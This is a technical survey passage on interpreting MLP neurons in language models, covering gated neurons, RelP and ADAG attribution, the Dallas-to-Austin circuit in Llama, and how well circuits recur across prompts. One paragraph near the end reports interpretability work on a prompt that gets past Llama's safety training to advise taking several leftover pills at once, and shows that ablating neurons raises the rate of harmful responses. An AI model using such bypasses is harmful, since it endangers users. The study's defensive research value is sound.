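The gate and linear-input weights have a cosine of about 0.72, so the two readings would have opposite signs only about 25% of the time if streams were spread evenly in all directions. On real text, the gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative for 67.7% of tokens. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it usually pushes "again" down. The next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the neuron may help the model predict that word rather than "again".

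Both readings were negative for 17.3% of tokens, which gives a small positive activation through the closed gate. The strongest examples in this group are closely related to "again", such as the word "once" in "once again". Here the neuron strengthens a prediction that the residual stream already contains. The researchers found no obvious pattern in the two remaining cases.

A list of the neuron's strongest activations would have missed the group with both readings negative, where activations reach only 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 over all four cases. The top 25 texts that Geva and colleagues used for each ReLU neuron would be a poor guide to this kind of neuron. Other work also supports separating the signs. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are single gated neurons split by the sign of their activation.

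The sorted examples show when the "again" neuron is active, but not how much it affects the model's predictions. Its direct effect on "again" might be small at tokens where both readings are negative, and the model might predict "once again" just as well without it. Ablating the neuron only at those tokens would settle this. A follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues, summarised in *Closed Gates Leak*, gives more general evidence that closed gates matter. It found that neurons that write against their own input have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

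### What the weights leave open

Comparing weights takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron, whereas collecting the activations for *GLUScope* took about five days on one GPU. But the weights don't show which streams occur in practice.

How often the gate is open can determine whether a neuron enriches or depletes on average. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron always has a linear reading of 1 and a gate reading of either 2 or −2. It adds 1.76 units of its output vector when the gate is open and subtracts 0.24 when it is closed. If the gate is open for 10% of tokens, the average contribution is 0.1 × 1.76 − 0.9 × 0.24 = −0.04, so the neuron slightly reduces the direction it reads even though its weights place it in an enrichment class.

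*GLUScope* reports that a neuron's gate tends to be open less often the more similar its linear-input and output weights are. The reversal is therefore most likely in neurons classified as enriching based on their weights.

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) measured the same relationship while taking typical inputs into account. They calculated which change in the stream would most increase each neuron's activation, averaged this direction over many inputs and compared it with the neuron's output weights. In a 405-million-parameter model without gates, the output weights of 83% of neurons pointed against this direction. They warn that for gated neurons, comparing the weights alone can give a different result from using the average, because the gate's value may be negative on average.

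Their results for OLMo-1B look like such a disagreement. They examined the 16 neurons in each layer with the strongest relationship between input and output. On average, these neurons wrote against their input in every layer except the last, where they reinforced it. Gerstner and Schütze's cosines suggest roughly the reverse, with enrichment in the earlier layers and depletion at the end. Gates that are usually closed could explain the difference, but so could the choice of neurons, since 16 of the 8,192 in a layer may not be typical.

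Gerstner and Schütze also looked for neurons that switch attention heads on or off in OLMo-7B, using a score like the one Gurnee and colleagues used in GPT-2 Medium. One neuron in layer 30 scored highly for 15 heads in layer 31. Whether it turns those heads down or up depends on the sign of its activation, which they guessed from the cosine between its gate and linear-input weights. The same method gave the wrong sign for the "again" neuron, so path ablation on real text would be needed to confirm what this one does.

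### A gate that closes completely

A different design removes the leak. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP block with a layer in which a separate gating network selects a few neurons for each token and leaves out the rest. The output is

sum over the selected neurons of rᵢ (kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where rᵢ is the gating network's score for neuron i. There is no Swish or ReLU, so once the network has made its selection, the rest of the layer is linear. A selected neuron can still add or subtract, but one that the network leaves out contributes exactly zero.

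The layer has 16 groups of neurons, and the gating network selects eight neurons from each group, or 128 in total. In the largest size that Schug describes, each group has 12,544 neurons, so a token uses fewer than 0.1% of them. Scoring every neuron separately would be slow, so the network computes only 224 scores per group, in two lists of 112. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each list.

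Schug compared models of up to four billion parameters at four computing budgets, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each design. The new layer had a competitive perplexity at every budget against GeLU blocks, Swish-gated blocks and two designs that select among larger or equally small units. Schug also modified the layer in a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Version of the layer | Test perplexity |
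|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18.19 |
| Gating network from PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron units | 18.30 |
| Swish applied to each neuron's linear reading | 20.64 |
| GeLU applied to it | 20.84 |
| ReLU applied to it | 21.09 |

All three activation functions made predictions worse, possibly because they largely remove negative readings, which would leave each neuron much less able to subtract. If so, the ability to write with either sign is useful to the model, even though it makes the neurons harder to interpret. The training runs were small by current standards, and an equal number of operations doesn't mean equal training time, because today's hardware suits dense layers better.

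For the interpretability tests, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A token's gating scores show which neurons process it and how strongly, so one can compare tokens by their scores. In the third layer, the closest matches for "dog" in one sentence included "cat", "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse". The closest matches for the name "Max" were mostly other names, but those for "wore" were more distant and had no apparent connection to the word.

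These comparisons describe sets of up to 128 neurons, so they don't show that any single neuron has a readable function. Schug also doesn't compare them with activation patterns in an ordinary MLP, which might group animals and names in much the same way.

The design lets researchers change which neurons process a token without changing the neurons' input. Schug took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories often continue with "slow", and copied the gating scores from one prompt into the other. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the adjective for the prompt that supplied the scores. The effect was larger at the noun than at "was", and larger when Schug replaced the scores in all four layers than in any one layer. The selection of neurons therefore carries some information about which adjective should follow. The effect was moderate, and Schug suggests that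 other parts of the model, such as the embeddings, may also hold some of these associations.

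## The Llama neuron that helps turn a state into its capital

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. A neuron involved in the first step may affect the answer only through neurons involved in the second, so its direct effect on the logits reveals little about its role. Arora and colleagues traced such chains in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model with 32 layers. They found that changing just neuron 8079 in layer 23 could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of their questions.

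### Dividing the credit with RelP

Their method, relevance patching or RelP, multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does. Integrated gradients handles nonlinear steps by averaging over many gradients, whereas RelP removes most of the nonlinearity. It runs the model normally and records the divisor in each normalisation step, the fraction by which Swish multiplies its input, and every head's attention weights. It then treats these values as constants when it computes the gradient.

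The only nonlinear step left is the product inside each gated neuron. If f is the recorded Swish fraction, the neuron's activation is

a = f × (g · x) × (k · x)

With a gate reading of 2 and a linear reading of 1, f is 0.88 and the activation is 1.76. The gradient with respect to the gate reading is 0.88 × 1, and multiplying it by the reading of 2 gives a credit of 1.76. The gradient with respect to the linear reading is 0.88 × 2, and multiplying it by the reading of 1 also gives 1.76. The two credits add up to 3.52, twice the activation, so RelP halves the gradient at the product and each reading gets 0.88. Without this rule, credit would double at every gated neuron along a path, and a path through three of them would get eight times the credit it should.

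With the halving rule, the scores across the residual stream at any layer add up to the output the researchers want to explain. Integrated gradients has a similar property, but Arora and colleagues used ten gradient computations for it and one for RelP.

However, a fair division of credit doesn't predict the effect of an ablation. Suppose an earlier neuron supplies 1.5 of the gate reading of 2 and none of the linear reading. Its credit under RelP is 1.5 × 0.88 / 2 = 0.66. Removing it would lower the gate reading to 0.5 and the activation from 1.76 to 0.31, a fall of 1.45.

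RelP's scores also omit the effects that entropy neurons have by changing the normalisation divisor and that attention deactivation neurons have by changing attention weights. A circuit traced with RelP may therefore leave out some of the neurons that act most like gates.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed the method at about the same time. They compared its estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 prompts in eight models, the largest with seven billion parameters. RelP was more accurate than attribution patching, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. But when Arora and colleagues ran it on a benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a version of attribution patching.

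### Scoring the connections between neurons

The same calculation gives a score for the connection, or edge, between two neurons:

edge score = source's activation × gradient of the target's activation with respect to it

In the example above, the earlier neuron's edge score is 0.66, or 37.5% of the target's activation. If the target has a score of 0.8 logits, then 37.5% of that, or 0.3 logits, flows through this connection.

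A source neuron can also influence the target through neurons in the layers between them. The edge score measures the total effect on the target if RelP lets the gradient pass through those MLP blocks, but only the direct effect if RelP stops the gradient there. A direct effect passes through no other MLP neuron, though an attention head may still carry the signal from one token to another.

Arora and colleagues compared the two versions using the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for a grammar task, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them. The edges chosen by the direct version had better faithfulness and completeness than those chosen with integrated gradients. The direct version reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, even though the number of neurons is manageable.

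### A test on subject-verb agreement

The grammar task was subject-verb agreement, where a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The task had four versions, from two-word subjects to sentences with relative clauses. For each version, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

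To test a circuit, they set every MLP neuron outside it to its average activation and measured D, the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. Then

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D with all neurons averaged) / (D normally − D with all neurons averaged)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their average values and the others left unchanged. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

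The circuit mentioned earlier, with about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, came close to both values. The number of different neurons may be smaller, because the count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units. The attention heads kept working throughout, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

When the researchers chose circuits with integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. With RelP, the two kinds of circuit were about the same size. The difference was larger between neurons and the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. This fits the earlier point that neurons, unlike the stream's coordinates, are special directions. Tests on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters gave similar results.

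A small circuit can still be misleading. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence of this for models trained to have mostly zero weights, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and performance. The completeness test gives some protection, because if a circuit reproduced the behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use, averaging its neurons would leave the normal route working.

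The neurons in a 500-unit circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" also form a sensible sequence. At "secretaries" and "near", the high-scoring neurons are generally in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the high-scoring neurons are mostly in the last few layers and respond to the form of the verb.

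### Tracing Dallas to Austin

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used learned features instead of neurons to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions of this form for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and had the model continue after "Answer:". For each question, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens.

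This selected 257 neurons for Dallas. A language model had written descriptions of these neurons for an earlier project, and the researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups and steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
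| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

The changes matched the groups' names. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. The state group was the exception, and Arora and colleagues don't explain why. The model may not need the word "state" in the question, since "capital" and "Dallas" already make "Austin" a likely answer.

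Arora and colleagues call it striking that the six groups match the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they already knew which groups to expect when they chose 23 neurons from 257. Steering is a better test of the groups, but they used a different multiplier for each group, and the more extreme multipliers push neurons far from their normal activations.

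The choice of output may also have hidden some relevant neurons. The five most likely tokens for this question include both "Austin" and "Texas". A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and subtracts 1 from that of "Texas" helps "Austin" outrank "Texas", but it would score zero because it leaves the sum unchanged. A neuron that raises all five logits equally would score highly without affecting which token ranks highest among them. The grammar test avoided both problems by using the difference between two logits.

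### Steering neuron 8079

Neuron 8079 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Its negative activations are described as representing the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. Llama's neurons can have negative activations because they are gated. For all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question.

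For most questions, steering this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The change presumably comes from turning the neuron down, since it had a high score for supporting the normal answer. The range of multipliers was much narrower than for the groups.

The neuron can't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it writes a multiple of the same vector whichever state the question is about. It could be a memory in a weaker sense, with input weights that match a request for a capital and output weights that make the names of capitals more likely in general. Other neurons would then supply the information about Texas that determines which capital the model names.

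The neuron could also be a gate. Eight layers follow layer 23, and neurons there might convert "Texas" into "Austin" only when neuron 8079 is active. Turning the neuron down would make the state more likely relative to its capital in either case, so the steering results fit both explanations. Measuring the neuron's effect on the gap between "Austin" and "Texas" with all later components held at their normal values would isolate its direct effect. The larger that effect, the stronger the evidence that the neuron is a memory rather than a gate.

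Arora and colleagues see the neuron as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in a separate internal step. The switch to "Texas" supports this because the question never mentions Texas, so the model must have connected Dallas with its state. It answers with the state when the next step fails.

This doesn't show that neuron 8079 comes after the Texas neurons in a chain, though. If it responds only to the word "capital", it works in parallel with the step from Dallas to Texas, and a later layer combines the two signals. One could test this by copying its activation from a question about California into the one about Dallas. If "Austin" stayed about as likely, the neuron would resemble the 12 neurons for multiple-choice questions described earlier. It is therefore safer to call the neuron "part of a step" than a "memory" or a "gate".

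### Hand selection and machine-written descriptions

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand from their circuits for the capitals questions and other case studies. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, and the researchers considered them uninformative because they were always active. That is a good reason to leave them out of an explanation specific to capitals, but they may still be necessary for the answer. Testing this would require ablating them.

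The written descriptions can also leave out what a neuron does in a particular task. When the researchers traced two-digit addition, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributed to the output almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents, so someone choosing neurons by their descriptions would probably have overlooked it.

Arora and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits still had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that both the grouping and the descriptions needed better methods. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates both. For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG computes how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the logit of each likely answer. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, scoring each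 pair by the harmonic mean of the two similarities, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 therefore score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This scoring keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it.

Language models then describe what activates each group and which answers it favours. Other model runs predict the group's scores from those descriptions alone, and the correlation with the true scores measures how good the descriptions are. On eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand from the Dallas circuit, machine-written descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the machine because its score for each group is the best of 20 attempts.

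ADAG sorted the neurons from all the capitals questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers chose by hand. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group, labelled "capital city first token", to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Zeroing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%, consistent with its label.

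The "capital city first token" group has a similar effect to neuron 8079. According to its descriptions, the group responds to the word "capital" and promotes the names of many capitals. If neuron 8079 works the same way, it probably works in parallel with the neurons that identify Texas. The group had a similar effect on the question whose answer is "Sacramento", where zeroing the group made "California" the top answer at 87.1%.

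Automatic labels still need checking against the raw descriptions, some of which are garbled. The input description for the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of locations. ADAG also worked less well on addition. For 18 + 24, neither zeroing nor doubling any group changed the top answer from 42.

The researchers repeated the capitals experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Zeroing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" lowered the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. Zeroing a broader group for capitals lowered it to 1.0%, but the top output became a formatting mark rather than "Texas". This shows that the answer depended on the broader group, but a switch to "Texas" would have revealed more about the group's role.

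ADAG can also help explain why a prompt gets past a model's safety training. The researchers traced a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to tell a user in a hurry to take several leftover pills at once. A group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" seemed to steer the model towards safer answers. Zeroing their activations raised the share of harmful responses from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activations of another group of 23 neurons, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, raised the share to 90%. Some of these increases may reflect general damage to the model, since zeroing the "pills" group also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

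### Whether the ranking guarantees large effects

Any method that ranks neurons by gradients has so many to choose from that it will find some with large effects, even if they have no meaningful roles. If the effects of Llama's 458,752 neurons were random draws from a normal distribution, the largest would typically be about 4.7 standard deviations above the average. Finding a neuron that changes the answer is therefore unsurprising by itself.

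This objection doesn't explain several results in the first study. The grammar circuits worked on prompt pairs that weren't used to choose them. Circuits chosen by the same kind of ranking had to be 100 times larger when the units were coordinates of the MLP output, so ranking alone doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Neuron 8079 came from the circuit for Dallas, yet steering it had the same effect on most of the 50 questions. Steering also changed the answer to the right state, whereas general damage should often produce unrelated words.

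ADAG lists the effects of zeroing 25 groups of neurons on the Dallas question. All the neurons had passed the same ranking, but "Austin" stayed at 94% or higher in 22 cases. Only one group changed the top answer, and its effect matched its label. Gradient scores are therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on a group, perhaps because other neurons can make up for its loss.

Neither study seems to include the most direct control for neuron 8079: steering other neurons in nearby layers that have similar scores but unrelated descriptions. If many of them also changed "Austin" to "Texas", the result would reflect how easily the model defaults to the state's name. If few did, the case that this neuron has a particular role in naming capitals would be much stronger.

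## Whether the same neurons matter on other prompts

Steering the capital neuron changed Llama's answer to most of 50 questions, but the questions all had the same form. The patching evidence for the "an" neuron comes from a single pair of prompts. Neither result shows whether the neuron would still matter if the wording or the task changed. Several studies from 2026 address this by finding the important parts of a model separately for each of many prompts, then comparing them across prompts.

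### How much of a circuit recurs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks. Three of the tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic and indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and should continue with "Frodo". The other three were multiple-choice tests, one on the colours of objects in a short passage and two on science at different levels of difficulty. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

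A prompt's circuit was the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores on that prompt. The task's circuit was the set of neurons that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. Then

reuse = average over prompts of (neurons in both the prompt's circuit and the task's circuit) / (neurons in the prompt's circuit)

Suppose the circuit for each question about a capital has ten neurons. Two respond to the word "capital" and appear in every circuit, while the other eight respond to particular cities and states and appear in only a few, so reuse is 20%.

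Li and Subramani found that the median reuse of neurons was 3.9% with the attribution method EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients that compares each prompt with a contrasting one, and 4.5% with another method, RelP. When they applied the same procedure to whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the medians were 88.6% and 78.4%.

Part of this gap comes from the number of units available. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and blocks, so a circuit has room for 24 of them, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits that each contain 24 of them must share at least 22, however different the prompts are. By contrast, if each circuit were a random 10% of the model's 239,616 neurons, practically no neurons would appear in half of the circuits, so 3.9% is low but far above chance.

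To find out whether the recurring neurons matter, Li and Subramani set them to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing equally many random neurons outside the task's circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random neurons − accuracy without the task's circuit) / normal accuracy

The average was 0.49 with EAP-IG and 0.50 with RelP. Removing the recurring neurons therefore lowered the models' accuracy by about half of its normal level, beyond any drop from removing random neurons. But these groups are large (a task's circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 2,242 neurons on average), so the result doesn't show that any one neuron matters much.

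The neurons were also fairly specific to their tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. For heads and blocks, these differences were only 0.7 and 5.4 points. Another task's circuit is a more demanding control than random neurons because it also consists of neurons the model uses.

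Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred on this task left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between prompts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since it removes more than 1,000 features per prompt in one case and only 256 in the other.

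The attribution method affected which neurons counted as important. For the same task and model, only 16% of the neurons that either method selected were in both circuits. Few neurons recurred across prompts under either method, and the ones that did largely differed between the two.

### What a new wording changes

All the addition prompts in that study have the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so the reuse of neurons across them doesn't show whether the same neurons matter when the wording changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) varied the wording in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, but their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, not individual neurons. They found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which followed several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially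 within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template for two other tasks and in Pythia 160M.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in an unlimited number of ways. They add that changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on a new phrasing. In one case, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

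There is good evidence for their warning about new phrasings, but the data don't fully support the argument that no complete circuit can be found. Unlimited phrasings don't require unlimited circuits, and the agreement templates in GPT-2 Small needed only about two. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a principled way to predict which phrasings share a circuit.

Some of the variation between circuits also comes from the methods used to find them. EAP-IG changes the input in small steps from one prompt to a contrasting one and records the gradient at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's activation. The resulting score can be inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose the activation stays at 0 for the first half of the steps, where the gradient is 3, and rises to 2 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG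 multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 2 and gives a score of 4, although the change in activation contributed only 1 × 2 = 2 to the output.

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. They drew several samples of 1,000 prompts with the same template and compared the resulting circuits. Overall, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's did. They also used CEAP when they compared templates, so this error can't explain the two groups.

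Other errors may still make prompts look more different than they are. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a sentence for which EAP-IG failed to find a small, faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small. However, circuits it found for paraphrases of the sentence reproduced the model's behaviour on the original, which would be surprising if the model handled the paraphrases with entirely different parts. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to scoring connections one at a time when their effects depend on one another.

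Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. On indirect object identification, circuits of 1,000 connections, each chosen for a single prompt, recovered on average less than 50% of the model's behaviour on that prompt. One circuit chosen for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall behaviour on the dataset. Li and Subramani scored each prompt separately, so their figures of 3.9% and 4.5% probably understate how many neurons the prompts share.

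A milder change to the prompt has a smaller effect. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added neutral prefixes to prompts for Gemma 2 2B and compared the ten highest-scoring units before and after. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are part of a more interpretable replacement for the model, not its own MLP blocks. On factual prompts, the average change amounted to replacing one or two of the ten units. The change was much smaller on sentiment classification.

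Wu and colleagues tested whether training code-writing models to have mostly zero weights makes them use the same circuit for different phrasings. The circuits for different phrasings overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level, so the sparser models may have been using the same parts for more purposes.

A poor faithfulness score on one prompt is also weak evidence that a circuit has failed to transfer. Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's output between two prompts divided by the change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.20, faithfulness is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.19. Wu and colleagues found scores that deviated from perfect faithfulness by as much as 80, and they attribute the extreme cases mostly to small denominators.

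### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Arithmetic is a useful test because the same problem can take very different forms. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", as Naganna and colleagues describe it. Each neuron responds to a narrow pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and many neurons together produce the answer. For 18 + 24, one neuron might make every answer from 40 to 49 more likely and another every answer ending in 2, so 42 would be the only answer raised by both.

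Nikankin and colleagues worked almost entirely with symbols. Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same neurons also matter for word problems and Python code. They used three Llama models, whose tokenizers represent every whole number up to 999 as one token. For each operation and format, they ranked neurons using 100 problems that the model solved correctly, then looked for neurons near the top of the rankings for all three formats. They considered only the last token of the prompt and, in Llama 3 8B, only layers 16 and above.

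The neuron sets for the three formats overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as lower-ranked neurons were added. With every late-layer neuron outside the shared set averaged out, the model did addition and subtraction almost normally when the shared set contained roughly 100 to 500 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Multiplication and division needed more. Averaging out the shared neurons instead quickly damaged performance, while averaging out random neurons had little effect.

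They also copied the shared neurons' activations from successful runs into failed ones, using problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. The transfer experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that late layers can use these neurons' outputs in much the same way across formats. But by the last token, the late-layer neurons may already be promoting a particular answer, so copying their activations could copy that answer. The model might still use different components to read a word problem and a line of code, and the failures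 might begin in those components.

The neurons' roles are also only partly stable. The researchers assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of heuristics, separately for each format. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher. The average overlap between pairs of formats was 0.75, where 1 means identical.

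### Why one neuron can recur while most change

Li and Subramani found only about 4% reuse for addition in Gemma 2 2B. This finding and the arithmetic results of Naganna and colleagues can both be right about the same kind of neuron, though they seem to conflict. A neuron that detects sums ending in 2 matters for about a tenth of problems, so it cannot appear in half of the prompt circuits. Naganna and colleagues could still find it because they combined results over many problems, then ranked neurons by average effect plus one standard deviation, which favours neurons with large effects on only some problems.

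The same reasoning explains how one neuron could affect the answers to most of 50 questions about capitals. They all ask for a capital, so a neuron that responds to this request can have the same role in each. A neuron for Texas matters only when the city is in Texas. Only the first neuron would count towards reuse, even if the model needs both to answer "Austin".

Which prompts a neuron should recur on therefore depends on the claim being made about it. A neuron that supposedly helps to name capitals should recur across states, while one that supposedly stores the capital of Texas should recur across rewordings of that question, as in Dai's filter for fact neurons, but not across states.

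### Whether another group would do as well

Even if a group of neurons matters reliably, the model may not need that particular group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Tekin Yavuz, describes an experiment from *Neural networks are already clean*, a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3 32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

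The essay uses the example to support the broader claim that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. Other work supports this well. Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave circuits about as small as those built from autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found neuron circuits and feature circuits almost equally necessary and equally specific to their tasks, although the feature circuits were about a tenth of the size. Average reuse was 9.4% for neurons and 17.3% for features, with most of the difference coming from addition, so training autoencoders did little to stop circuits from changing between prompts. However, the claim covers many neurons, not most, and a researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 random Gemma neurons described earlier.

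Yavuz accepts the Goodfire experiment as a real causal test and asks how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test all of them. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz tested each model only on questions where it could answer both the separate steps and the whole question, which left 11 each for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, and 10 for Gemma 3 1B.

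Yavuz recorded neuron activations on a prompt that asked only the first step of a question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied them into the model's run on the full question. For each question, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons whose copied activations most favoured the intermediate answer. Copying the activations of all 12 put the intermediate answer ahead of the right one for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never put the intermediate answer ahead.

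The whole group was rarely necessary. In the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that reversed the order had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all the questions, the smallest subset ranged from one to eight neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the order in 3 of the 10 questions that the full group reversed in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

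Separate subsets were much more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

This pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse the order, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The measured effects did roughly add up, and an additive model explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Two separate subsets that each reverse the order may therefore be parts of one pool of evidence rather than two mechanisms.

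Yavuz also cites stronger evidence that circuits may not be unique. Maxime Méloux and colleagues enumerated possible explanations of small networks trained on toy tasks, and usually found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. Xi Chen and colleagues found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models.

The neuron groups in Yavuz's two-step questions did transfer to new wordings. When the researcher repeated the tests on rephrased questions, the 4,095 non-empty subsets ranked almost identically by effect, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But the same neurons had little effect on other two-step questions, where they typically reduced the right answer's lead over the intermediate answer by 9% to 18%. On their own question, they reduced it by more than 150%, and any reduction above 100% puts the intermediate answer ahead.

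### Why two ablations can disagree

The experiment on multiple-choice questions about capitals, described in connection with BERT, comes from the same study. The two-step questions gave a different result. These are the median shares of the lead that each change removed:

| Questions | Neurons set to zero | Neurons given values from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Qwen3 0.6B | 27% | About 0% |
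| Two-step, Qwen3 1.7B | 131% | 137% |

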